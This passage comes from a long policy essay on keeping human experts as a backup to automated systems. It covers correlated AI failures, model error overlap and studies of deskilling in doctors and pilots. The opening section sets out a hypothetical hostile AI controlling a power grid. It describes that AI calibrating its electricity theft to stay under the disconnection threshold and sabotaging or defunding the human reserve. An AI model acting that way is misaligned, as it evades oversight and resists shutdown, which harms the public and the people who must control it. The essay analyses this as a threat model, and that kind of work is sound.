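| Deaths among insulin users | 50,000 | 500 |
| Value of those lives | $250 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Total | $850 billion | About $11 billion |

If the minister looks ten years ahead and the theft would otherwise continue, she should disconnect the system once the amount it steals each year exceeds a tenth of the total cost of disconnecting it. With a reserve, which costs $500 million a year, that limit is about $1.1 billion, slightly more than the system already takes. She would disconnect it if the theft rose to 10% of the electricity, so a system that could work this out would have a reason to keep its theft at around 5%. The reserve could have this effect without ever restarting anything. Without a reserve, the limit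 is $85 billion a year, more than four times the value of all the country's electricity, so the system could take everything it wanted short of causing a blackout.

The figures are invented, and they leave out deaths from hunger, cold and dirty water, which would widen the gap. They also depend on the switch working and the system responding to incentives, so they apply only to machines that people can still disconnect. Under those conditions, the same reasoning applies to a company or faction that controls the grid.

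The critics' best reply is that a reserve that threatens an AI gives the AI a reason to remove it. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* implies this when it says that an AI restrained only by the harm people can do to it would be better off without those people. A hostile AI running the grid might sabotage the reserve's factory, or lobby through its owners to cut the reserve's budget. The risk would be greatest while the reserve was half built, when it was already a visible threat but could not yet run anything. A country could avoid that period by training its crews before it handed over the grid.

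## Whether machines could all fail at once

Much of the dispute over an expert reserve depends on whether machines fail separately or together. Spare machines are enough if each fails on its own, but if one fault can stop them all, a country needs a backup without that fault, which could be human experts or machines of a different design.

### The arithmetic of spare machines

Suppose a hospital has three surgical robots, any of which can handle its emergencies, and each is out of order 1% of the time. If they fail independently, the share of time when none of them works is

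0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001,

or one part in a million. That is about 32 seconds a year. Now suppose that a shared fault, such as a bad software update, also disables all three robots 0.1% of the time. The hospital then has no working robot for almost nine hours a year, about a thousand times as long. The shared fault is ten times rarer than an ordinary breakdown, but it accounts for nearly all the time when no robot works.

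The value of a further backup depends more on whether it shares the fault than on how reliable it is:

| Extra backup | Time with nothing working |
|---|---|
| None | 8.8 hours a year |
| A fourth robot that shares the fault | 8.8 hours a year |
| A surgeon who is unable to help half the time | 4.4 hours a year |
| A robot that fails 1% of the time but does not share the fault | 5 minutes a year |

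An out-of-practice surgeon is a better addition than a fourth robot of the same kind, even though the robot works 99% of the time. A robot that shared no faults with the others would be far better than either. The claim that machines can back up machines therefore depends on whether anyone can build such a robot and be confident that it doesn't share the others' faults.

These averages don't show how long each failure lasts. A fault present 0.1% of the time might stop the machines for about nine hours every year, or for eight weeks about once every 150 years. A nine-hour failure would be a nuisance to the imaginary country with eight weeks of insulin, but an eight-week failure would use up its whole stock.

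### Three outages and the people who repaired them

On July 19, 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers running its Falcon software. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Many of the affected devices ran critical services, so airlines cancelled thousands of flights and some large hospitals cancelled elective surgery.

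CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a new type of detection rule that expected 21 inputs when the software supplied only 20. Earlier rules accepted any value for the 21st input, so the software never had to read it. The July 19 update was the first to require a specific value, and computers crashed when they tried to read the missing input. The program that checked updates before release missed the problem because it was also written for 21 inputs. CrowdStrike also released the update to everyone at once, and releasing it in stages would have limited the damage.

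CrowdStrike corrected the update within 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers could not download the correction, so somebody had to go to each one and repair it by hand. Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, detected disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals they could monitor over the internet. Most hospital services recovered within six hours, but about 8% took more than two days. About 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows installations were online again by July 29, ten days after the crash.

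Dennis, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, describe the repairs at their employer, ECU Health, which runs nine hospitals in North Carolina. ECU Health counted 8,647 crashes across about 14,500 devices. Restarting fixed most of them, and technical staff repaired another 729 by hand, in some cases by deleting the faulty file. Nurses kept giving medication using mobile phones that the update had not reached. The patient records system stayed up, partly because the outage began at night, when many of its servers were idle. Manual work made up for much of what was lost, but staff had to manage for only about a day, with most of their equipment intact.

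The outage also supports the case for using varied machines. Computers running Linux or macOS kept working because they did not use the faulty file, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details on Today's Outage*. A hospital with both affected and unaffected computers had a backup that needed no extra human skill.

A cloud outage in October 2025 began with a fault in automated software. Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power to other companies, and many of its services in Northern Virginia rely on a database called DynamoDB. Automated programs maintain the directory that other computers use to find the database. According to AWS, one of these programs deleted a plan for the directory as out of date while the plan was still in use, which removed every address for the database in that region. The deletion also left the automation unable to apply new plans, so operators had to correct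 the directory by hand.

The disruption lasted about fourteen and a half hours. InfoQ (2025) reported that it spread to other services that relied on the database, including the one that starts new servers. Akamai, which sells competing services, pointed out that firms got no protection from spreading their systems across several data centres in the region. Some of their instructions for switching over by hand relied on AWS controls that were also down. Customers who kept copies of their data in other regions could still reach them. People repaired the database, but nobody could have done its work by hand in the meantime.

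AI services have had similar trouble. On December 11, 2024, ChatGPT and OpenAI's other services were unavailable or badly degraded for more than four hours. By OpenAI's account, a new monitoring program had overloaded the systems that control its server clusters. Engineers found the cause within minutes but could not remove the program at first, because that required the same control systems. They regained access by reducing the load and adding capacity. Meanwhile, users could try a rival's chatbot or do the work themselves, as nearly all of them had done two years earlier.

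### Whether different AI models make the same mistakes

A backup can also fail by making the same mistake as the system it replaces. If an AI system misreads a fault in the power grid, a second system helps only if it reads the fault correctly. Researchers have used exam questions, judging tasks and programming problems to test how often different models share mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies built them.

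Taking a vote among models does not fix the errors they share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the vote often went against it.

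Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how much independent information a panel of models provides. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another or contradicted it. If k is the number of judges and φ the average correlation between their errors, the number of independent votes is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

Nine judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be equivalent to only about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

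Kohli estimates that panels of people provide roughly twice as many independent votes, which seems to favour a human backup, but the study may overstate how independent people are. It used the majority view of 100 people as the "correct" answer to each item, so a mistake that most people shared would have counted as correct.

Choosing models from different companies helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how often two models both accept a false claim:

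p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Here p₁ and p₂ are the models' separate error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each model accepts 1% of false claims and their errors are independent, both accept the same 0.01% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.25, about what the study measured between models' written answers, both accept the same 0.26%, or 26 times as many.

When Gorbett and his co-authors read the models' internal signals instead of their answers, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. Shared mistakes fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims, and they rose slightly with another way of reading the signals. The individual models' error rates mattered more than who had built them.

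Pairwise comparisons can also understate how often a whole group of models fails at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 5.2% of the problems, more than twice the 2.3% expected from their pairwise correlations. That is only 17 problems, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. The models tested included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, but companies have since released stronger models that might solve some of those 17.

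Programs written independently can still fail on the same inputs, whether people or AI agents write them. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 students each write their own version of a missile-defence program without consulting one another. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), running 48 of the resulting programs on a million test cases. At least two programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the programs contained the same geometric error, even though different agents had written them in different programming languages.

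Redundancy still helped. When Ron and colleagues took a majority vote within every possible group of three programs, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131 per million. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found a smaller benefit across 224 problems and twelve models. Voting among five programs raised reliability from 88% to 91%, less than half the gain that independent failures would have allowed. The share was less than a third when one model had written all the programs in a group.

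Better models could share a larger fraction of their mistakes and still be safer. Suppose two models each accept 10% of false claims, with a correlation of 0.3. By the formula, both accept the same 3.7% of false claims. If later models accept only 1% each but their correlation doubles to 0.6, that overlap falls to 0.6%, about a sixth as much. The remaining mistakes would be harder to catch, since a second model would disagree less often. Human experts might catch some of them, though people with similar training also share mistakes, as Knight and Leveson's students did.

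These studies give good reason to doubt that a second model would catch the first one's mistakes, but none of them measures how often systems from different companies shut down at the same time.

### Storms, blackouts and chip shortages

A physical event can stop machines that have no software in common. A severe solar storm drives electric currents through long power lines, which can trip safety equipment and damage transformers. On March 13, 1989, such a storm blacked out Quebec in about 90 seconds and left six million people without power for around nine hours. Any AI systems that relied on that grid without backup power would have stopped, even if rival companies had built them.

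Solar storms do not injure people on the ground, so human experts could still work, although without much of their equipment. During the great storm of 1859, telegraph operators in Boston and Portland, Maine, disconnected their batteries and sent messages using the current that the storm produced in the line. Reserve grid workers who could switch equipment by hand would be useful after such a storm, but they would need a stock of spare transformers to replace any that burned out.

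A long blackout would eventually stop people from working, as well as machines. Spain and Portugal lost power on April 28, 2025, and operators restored nearly all of it by the next morning, using hydroelectric plants and power lines to France and Morocco. In a blackout that covered several continents and lasted for weeks, neighbouring countries would have no power to send. Some reservists would stay at home to look after their families, and a reserve without its own supplies would soon have to stop work.

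A halt in chip supply would take effect much more slowly. Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced chips, so a war or a major earthquake there could cut off supplies almost everywhere, but existing machines would keep running. If a fifth of those still working wore out each year, about half would be left after three years. The imaginary country needs the same three years to train insulin makers, so a government that acted promptly could train them in time if somebody could still teach them. This danger is therefore a better argument for keeping some teachers than for keeping thousands of experts on standby.

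Human experts can also fail from a common cause. A pandemic would disable people while the machines kept running, and a reserve whose members all lived and trained together could fall ill at the same time.

### Repair without people

People repaired every outage described above, so none shows how an economy without human repairers would cope. The outages were also small compared with the failure that supporters of a reserve worry about. CrowdStrike's update affected less than 1% of Windows machines, AWS's other regions kept working, and even the slowest of the three recoveries was nearly complete in ten days. The outages are good evidence that one fault can disable many machines and their backups, but weak evidence that a fault could disable nearly all machines for months.

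Full automation might make repairs faster. ECU Health received its first reports of crashes at 1:30 a.m., but nobody alerted the executive on call for more than two hours. Repair robots would have been available at that hour, and one per ward could have restored the 729 computers much sooner than a team of technicians driving between hospitals. Machines might also write software with fewer faults.

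Repair robots running the same security software would have crashed along with the computers. OpenAI's engineers could find another way in because they did not depend on the overloaded servers to function. A fully automated economy could give its repair machines separate software, power and communications, and the outages suggest that this would work for many faults. But it is hard to know whether the separation is complete. Before the directory failed, firms with several data centres in Northern Virginia probably thought that theirs was.

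A country could test its machines by shutting down one district and seeing whether machines elsewhere restored it without human help. Such tests would reveal many hidden connections, but only for the kinds of fault someone had thought to try.

Countries would learn only slowly from experience how likely their machines were to fail all at once. By the earlier calculation, a reserve of grid workers and insulin makers would be worth its cost if the chance of needing it were above 0.2% a year. A country would have to run for about 1,500 years without such a failure to be 95% confident, from experience alone, that the chance was lower. Observing 100 countries for 15 years would provide the same evidence only if their machines failed independently, which is uncertain.

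## How fast human skill fades when machines do the work

Human experts are a useful backup only if they can still do the job when the machines stop. Researchers have tested doctors, airline pilots, students and programmers who let machines do part of their work and then had to work without that help. Whether they did worse depended on the skill, how well they had first learned it and how recently they had practised.

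### Lost skill, missing skill and deference

Suppose Anna, Ben and Clara each read 100 scans that contain a tumour. Anna used to find 90 of the tumours by herself, but she has lost skill after five years of working with an AI system and now finds only 75 without it. Ben learned to read scans with AI's help and never developed the skill of classmates who trained without it, so he finds 60 by himself while they find 80. Clara still finds 90 by herself, but only 70 when the AI wrongly marks some of the scans as clear, because she trusts it over her own judgement, which is a form of automation bias.

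If the AI stops working, Clara is as good a backup as ever, but Anna and Ben are weaker ones. If the AI gives wrong answers because it is faulty or hostile, Clara will miss tumours she could have found on her own. Anna needs practice, Ben needs the training he missed, and Clara needs to write down her own answer before she sees the AI's. Testing them with the AI off would not reveal Clara's problem, and it could not distinguish Anna from Ben unless someone had also tested them years earlier.

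### Colonoscopy in Poland

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen as the doctor works. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that began using such software in late 2021. The clinics then switched it on or off by date, so the same doctors did some examinations with AI and some without.

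The main comparison covers only colonoscopies done without AI. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average. In the three months before the clinics introduced AI, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. In the three months afterwards, the figure was 145 of 648, or 22.4%. Allowing for chance, the true fall could plausibly be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

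The doctors still found about 0.06 advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, per examination. They therefore seem to have missed mostly less dangerous growths, although advanced ones were so rare that a change could easily have gone undetected.

This study was observational, meaning the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to start using AI. It also had no comparison group of doctors working without AI over the same months, so something else that changed that winter could have caused the decline.

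The clinics became busier after Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on January 1, 2022, which let them take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the later period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the earlier one. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and the study had no data on how long they spent looking. Patients in the later period were also slightly younger, which would lower the number of adenomas, but more of them were men, which would raise it. After Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age, sex and alarming symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower than before. They could not adjust for unrecorded differences, and for 37% of the patients they did not know the reason for the examination.

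Chance could also have exaggerated the fall. The clinic with the highest detection rate before AI, 39.7%, had the largest drop, 12.1 points. If that rate came from an unusually good three months, it would probably have fallen even without AI.

The most puzzling result of the Polish study is the detection rate with AI, which was 25.3%. That was lower than the same doctors had achieved before they had AI, though the difference could be due to chance. In contrast, *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a randomised trial of 685 patients in which AI raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. The Polish doctors may have lost so much skill that the software could not make up for it, or heavier workloads or different patients may have reduced detection whether the AI was on or off.

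Budzyń and colleagues favour lost skill as the explanation. They add that doctors in earlier trials who regularly used AI may have performed below their old standard when working without it, which would have made the AI look more helpful than it was. If so, part of the roughly 20% improvement that Appiah cites in favour of AI assistance may reflect the doctors' lost skill rather than the AI's help.

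Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may have kept their ability and used it differently. In a letter about the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors who expect software to spot growths may watch each frame less closely and pay more attention to exposing the whole bowel lining. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it harmless as long as hospitals preserve the abilities that doctors need when the software is absent or wrong. Budzyń and two of his co-authors replied that their study was meant only to generate hypotheses.

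### Later studies of colonoscopy

The closest later test found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 examinations, with each doctor working first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Mori had also worked on the Polish study. The team counted examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least five millimetres. This measure needs no laboratory result, but it depends on the doctor's estimate of size.

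The six experienced doctors found such a growth in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after it was removed. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rates were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. For the experienced doctors, the result is compatible with anything from a 24% fall in the odds of detection to a 12% rise, so a modest loss remains possible.

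The experienced doctors may have kept their skill because they never relied on the software. It did not improve their detection, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some of them may have been reluctant to use it. The less experienced doctors did benefit from the software, but they were still learning. Their final examinations took place on average 17 months after their first set, so the experience they gained in between could have hidden a loss of skill.

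Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Norwegian results differed from the Polish ones because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. The loss of skill may therefore be temporary, in which case members of an expert reserve could recover by working without AI again.

A Japanese study makes this explanation less convincing. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors for three years at a hospital with AI in half of its examination rooms. These doctors also kept using AI while the researchers measured their unaided detection, yet it did not fall. Doctors who had found the most adenomas before AI kept improving at unaided detection, and the others showed no significant change.

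The study analysed 4,712 examinations by 53 doctors, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Doctors could have improved over the three years for reasons unrelated to AI, which might again have hidden a loss of skill. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* notes that the study covered only one hospital and that the research team included developers of the software.

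| | Poland | Norway | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | 7 inexperienced, 6 experienced | 53, no novices |
| Length of study | 6 months | About 3.5 years | 3 years |
| Work without AI | On days when the AI was off | After doctors stopped using AI | In rooms without AI |
| Unaided detection | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | No significant change | No decline |

The two longer studies weaken the case that AI quickly erodes this skill, but they don't refute the Polish result, because neither separates the effects of AI from those of growing experience. A trial could separate them by randomly assigning doctors to work with or without AI, then testing both groups unaided.

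### Airline pilots

Pilots have worked with automation for much longer than doctors. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator and removed the automation piece by piece. The pilots averaged 17,844 flying hours, with 73% of those hours in aircraft with a navigation computer. All had learned to fly by hand on basic instruments, but only two still practised this even occasionally, and none practised navigating without the computer.

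The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact. On approach to the airport, they strayed from their assigned altitude in 5 of 48 cases when flying by hand without the display that shows pilots how to steer, compared with 1 of 48 on autopilot. They left their assigned course only once in 48 cases. None of these differences was statistically significant, but with 16 pilots, only a large difference would have been.

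Navigation went much worse. The pilots had to work out their position from radio beacons and charts, remember the next step and set up the equipment for it. Seven of the 16 were off by two nautical miles or more in judging where they should abandon the landing. Three descended below the minimum safe altitude for the approach, and six failed to fly the published heading when they climbed away. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a navigation error.

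The researchers also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the warnings that would have identified the fault. Nearly every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but many did not work out what it was in time. When one altimeter was faulty, 12 of the 16 pilots followed it away from their assigned altitude, even though other altimeters in the cockpit still worked. When all the airspeed readings were false, 15 pilots slowed until they triggered the warning that the wings were about to lose lift, and eight did so at least four times. Pilots who said they sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instruments did no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines may rehearse only a few familiar failures.

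About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors. Pilots may keep their navigation skills by following what the computer does, and lose them if they stop paying attention. But some pilots may be more easily distracted and would have navigated worse in any aircraft.

Casner and colleagues had no record of how these pilots performed before they used automation, so they could not measure how much skill each had lost. The navigation tasks may also have been harder than the steering tasks from the start. An older experiment avoids this problem. In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots until they were proficient, then tested them again after four months without flying. Casner and colleagues report that the pilots' hand control held up surprisingly well, but their memory for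 procedures and other thinking skills deteriorated significantly.

Pilots' skill at flying by hand does fade somewhat without practice. In *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016), 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand using basic instruments. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience or time since flight school.

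This conflicts less with Casner's result than it seems to. Casner and colleagues counted an error only when a pilot strayed beyond set limits, such as ten knots or 300 feet, while Haslbeck and Hoermann measured how far pilots were from the correct path. A pilot can become measurably less precise and still land safely. But Haslbeck and Hoermann did not assign pilots to long-haul or short-haul work, so other differences between the two groups may explain part of the gap.

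Pilots may also fail to notice that their skills have faded. Flight Safety Foundation's *Diminishing Skills?* describes a study in which 30 airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres without automation. They believed they were still highly skilled, but their performance on all five was below the standard for a US airline pilot's certificate. A reserve that relied on its members to assess their own skills could therefore overestimate how competent they still were.

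### People who never learn

Learners have no old skill to fall back on. Bastani and colleagues gave students access to the AI model GPT-4 and then tested them without it. After only four 90-minute sessions, students with unrestricted access scored 17% lower than students who had worked without AI, according to *The enrichment paradox*. For example, if the students without AI averaged 60 marks, those with unrestricted access would have averaged about 50.

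Another group used a version of GPT-4 that gave hints instead of answers, and these students did not score lower. This suggests that the harm comes from letting the machine do the exercise, not from using one at all. A reserve could train recruits with AI tutors if the recruits still had to solve the problems themselves.

*The enrichment paradox* fits a rate of forgetting to the 17% gap, but that gap is between two groups of students who took the same exam. It measures what one group failed to learn during the sessions, not what its members forgot. The difference matters because people often relearn a forgotten skill faster than they first learned it, while someone who never had the skill must learn it from scratch.

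Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran an experiment on programmers learning a new library (a collection of ready-made code). *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* reports that AI assistance could affect what the programmers learned, depending on how they used it. Like the students' results, this is evidence about gaining a skill, and it doesn't measure how long a skilled programmer would keep one.

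The less experienced doctors in Norway are a partial counterexample, since their detection was no lower after a period with AI. But they had each done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study. The software only pointed out possible growths, so throughout the study the doctors still had to steer the camera, look for growths themselves and remove them.

Hospitals can also stop teaching a skill without deciding to. In *De-skilling, mis-skilling, never-skilling* (Khozam, 2026), a pharmacy executive in England's National Health Service describes staff who learn to prescribe only on a computer as hospitals phase out paper. When the system goes down, experienced staff can go back to paper, but the newer staff never learned to prescribe that way.

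### People who could do better alone

In one study Khozam cites, family doctors worked through prescribing cases with software that was sometimes wrong. They changed 5.2% of their decisions from a correct answer to the software's incorrect one. Khozam presents this as an example of "mis-skilling", in which people see a wrong answer so often that it replaces what they know. But the figure shows only that the doctors deferred to the software. They had just given the right answer, and might well give it again the next day without the software.

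Expertise offers some protection against being misled by a machine's mistakes. Khozam describes research in which an incorrect computer diagnosis made people reading heart tracings much less accurate, especially those with less expertise. But *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity* cites a review that found automation bias in experts too and reported that neither training nor instructions had prevented it. Sánchez describes a trial in which wrong advice from an AI model misled doctors who had been trained to use AI.

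Doctors who defer to AI may lose skill over time. Pedersen and colleagues mention an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when AI was looking for growths. A doctor who waits for the software to mark something gets less practice at searching. She may also keep this habit when the software is off, which would produce a result like the Polish one before she had lost any ability. In that case, retraining would work quickly, since she would only have to start searching again.

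Deference to machines matters most for an expert reserve while the machines are still running. Surgeons who defer to robots could take over if every robot stopped, but they would be much less useful for noticing that the robots had begun to harm patients. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity* recommends tests that measure both lost skill and deference. A hospital could ask its doctors to find planted errors with the software off, and then with the software on but wrong. Doctors who passed only the first test would have the skill but could not be relied on to use it when the software is wrong.

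### From months to generations

The dependence argument is about what happens over generations, but the colonoscopy studies lasted from six months to about three and a half years, the students had four sessions, and the pilots were partway through their careers. None of this evidence gives a rate of skill loss that anyone could safely project over generations.

If the Polish doctors' detection rate kept falling by six percentage points every three months, they would find no adenomas after about 14 months. If it fell by the same proportion each time, they would find adenomas in about 11% of patients after a year and in less than 2% after three years. The Japanese doctors used AI for three years without any decline. Either the Polish fall had another cause, or it would have levelled off, or the two groups used their software very differently.

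All of these people still did much of the work themselves. The doctors steered the camera and could see the same picture as the software. The 747 pilots had flown an average of 623 hours in the previous year. Under full automation they would have stopped altogether, so these studies may greatly understate the loss. The 1971 experiment comes closer because its pilots stopped flying completely, but only for four months.

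On the other hand, people can lose a measurable amount of skill without becoming helpless. After AI arrived, the Polish doctors working without its help found adenomas at about four-fifths of their earlier rate, far better than someone with no training could do. In an emergency, a country would gladly accept surgeons who were four-fifths as good as before. The pilots' navigation errors are more worrying, because a single mistake about altitude can destroy an aircraft.

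Over generations, a skill's survival depends more on whether new experts are trained than on how fast existing ones forget. If surgeons work for 30 years and a country stops training new ones, half will have retired after 15 years. If the rest have lost a fifth of their skill, the country has 40% of its original surgical ability, compared with 50% if they had forgotten nothing. After 30 years, it has no surgeons in either case.

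People who never study surgery cannot operate, but it is harder to know whether a society that had lost all its surgeons could train new ones from books, recordings and machines. Studies of people who learned from human experts don't show whether it could. They also don't cover supersession, because the pilots were flying an aircraft designed for people to control.

### Whom to keep in practice

Skill at tasks that require thought or accuracy generally fades faster than skill at physical tasks, according to a 1998 research review cited in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity*. Casner and colleagues note that US flying rules reflect a similar difference. Pilots may go almost two years without flying before they lose the right to fly alone in clear weather, but only six months before they lose the right to fly on instruments.

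A reserve should therefore give the most frequent practice to people who diagnose faults and decide what to do next. In the imaginary country of ten million people, a grid worker may still be able to throw a heavy switch after a long break, but the controller who has to work out which switches are safe to throw when half the instruments are giving false readings would need to practise more often. Surgeons need both kinds of skill, so they would have to practise both stitching and deciding whether to operate.

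The exercises should also include faults that are new to the reservists. The pilots who practised dealing with puzzling instruments gained no measurable advantage in Casner's simulator. A grid controller who rehearsed the same three blackouts every year might be just as unprepared for a different one.

The country should give recent practice more weight than seniority when choosing experts. If the pilots' results apply to surgery, a surgeon who operated last month may be a better choice than a more distinguished one who stopped five years ago. A practical test would be a safer guide to the surgeons' skill than their own judgment of it.

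Physical skills last well only in people who learned them thoroughly. Casner and colleagues warn that their results may no longer hold if airlines reduce training in manual flight. Surgeons and engineers who trained before automation might keep their skills for some time with occasional practice, but later recruits would first need the same full training.

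## Whether anyone would pay to keep human expertise

Keeping experts in practice costs money. A surgeon who operates to stay in practice does work that a machine could do better, and a grid controller who runs a drill produces nothing. Employers, workers, customers or governments could pay for this practice. In 2026, economists and engineers published several mathematical models of how much skill would survive with and without that funding. Most of the models describe firms where people still work beside AI. The researchers chose many of the numbers for illustration, so the direction of each result is more informative than its size.

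### A firm that pays for all its mistakes

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, by Li Gan and Eric Gan, considers an organisation that has to catch a particular kind of error, such as a dangerous flaw in a software update. Its staff look for the error with the help of an automated checker that sometimes breaks down. The organisation decides how much to spend on its staff's skill, knowing that skill fades and that it will bear the loss from every error it misses.

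Evidence adds up in this model. If B is the evidence available to people without special training, K is the staff's skill and C is what the checker contributes, the share of errors caught is

Φ(√(B + K + C) − 1.645),

where Φ converts a score into a probability using the bell curve, and 1.645 comes from allowing false alarms on 5% of sound work. B is 0.25. When the checker is broken, the first unit of skill raises the share of errors caught from 13% to 30%. With a weak working checker (C = 2.25), the same unit raises it from 47% to 59%. With a strong one (C = 16), it raises it from 99.1% to 99.4%, which is hardly worth paying for.

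An organisation with a better checker therefore spends less on skill. This table shows what happens when the checker fails after a long period of working normally:

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | When it first fails | Five periods later | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Medium | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
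| Strong | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

The managers of the organisation with the strong checker foresee the loss of skill and accept it, because the checker prevents more harm in normal times than the missing skill causes during breakdowns. Over a long period that includes both, their organisation misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the organisation with the weak checker. Their total costs are also lower.

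It also recovers quickly, with a gap of only about six percentage points after ten periods. This assumes that new training starts to help in the very next period. A fully automated economy might have no teachers left, so its staff could remain near 21.5% for much longer.

The result also depends on people contributing something while the checker works. Gan and Gan point out that if people contributed only during breakdowns, a more accurate checker would not by itself make their skill less valuable. That would be the case under full automation, so how much a firm would pay to keep human experts would depend mainly on how often it expected the machines to fail.

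### A firm that pays for only some of them

Firms rarely pay for all the harm they cause. In the same model, an organisation with the medium checker keeps a skill level of 0.57 if it bears 30% of the harm, compared with 2.46 if it bears all of it. When the checker first fails, the organisation that bears 30% catches 23% of errors instead of 50%.

A firm that ignores the losses its mistakes cause others keeps less skill than it would if it counted them, which gives a government an economic reason to step in. There is no such reason when a firm pays for all its mistakes, even though it may keep very little skill, because it has already weighed the full harm against the cost of practice. A government would need another justification for making that firm keep more, such as limiting the worst possible loss, whatever the average loss.

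Because a firm can go bankrupt, it may bear only a very small share of the harm it causes. Suppose the company that makes insulin for the imaginary country of ten million people is worth $2 billion. If its machines fail and all 50,000 insulin users die, the harm is $250 billion at $5 million a life, but the company can lose at most $2 billion, or 0.8% of that. In Gan and Gan's illustration, an organisation with the medium checker never invests in skill if its share of the harm is below 6.1% for breakdowns that are independent from one period to the next, or below 3.4% for breakdowns that come in long spells. The thresholds for insulin would be different, but the company would have to be worth several times as much to reach even the lower of these two.

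Companies would have a real incentive to keep a working crew, because the only one still able to produce insulin in such a crisis could charge almost any price. But they could not rely on making that profit. A government facing 50,000 deaths would probably cap the price or take over the factory, and investors would know this in advance.

Managers may also be less far-sighted than those in the model. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* argues that financial markets reward quick gains more reliably than they reward spending on apprenticeships or spare capacity. If so, even a firm that would eventually bear all the losses from its mistakes might keep too little expertise, because the managers who cut the training budget may have left before anything goes wrong.

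### Enough skill to last until help arrives

Gan and Gan also give a formula for the size of a reserve that has to last until new training takes effect. If N is the skill needed, q is the share of skill that survives each period and L is the number of periods before new training counts, the reserve must start with at least

N / q^(L − 1).

Suppose 1 unit of skill is needed each period, people lose 10% of their skill each period, and training that starts when the machines fail adds no skill until four periods later. The reserve has to meet the need alone in the current period and the next three. If it starts at 1 unit, it falls to 0.9, 0.81 and then 0.729, so it is too small after the first period. To still have 1 unit in the fourth period, it has to start at 1 divided by 0.9 cubed, or about 1.372 units.

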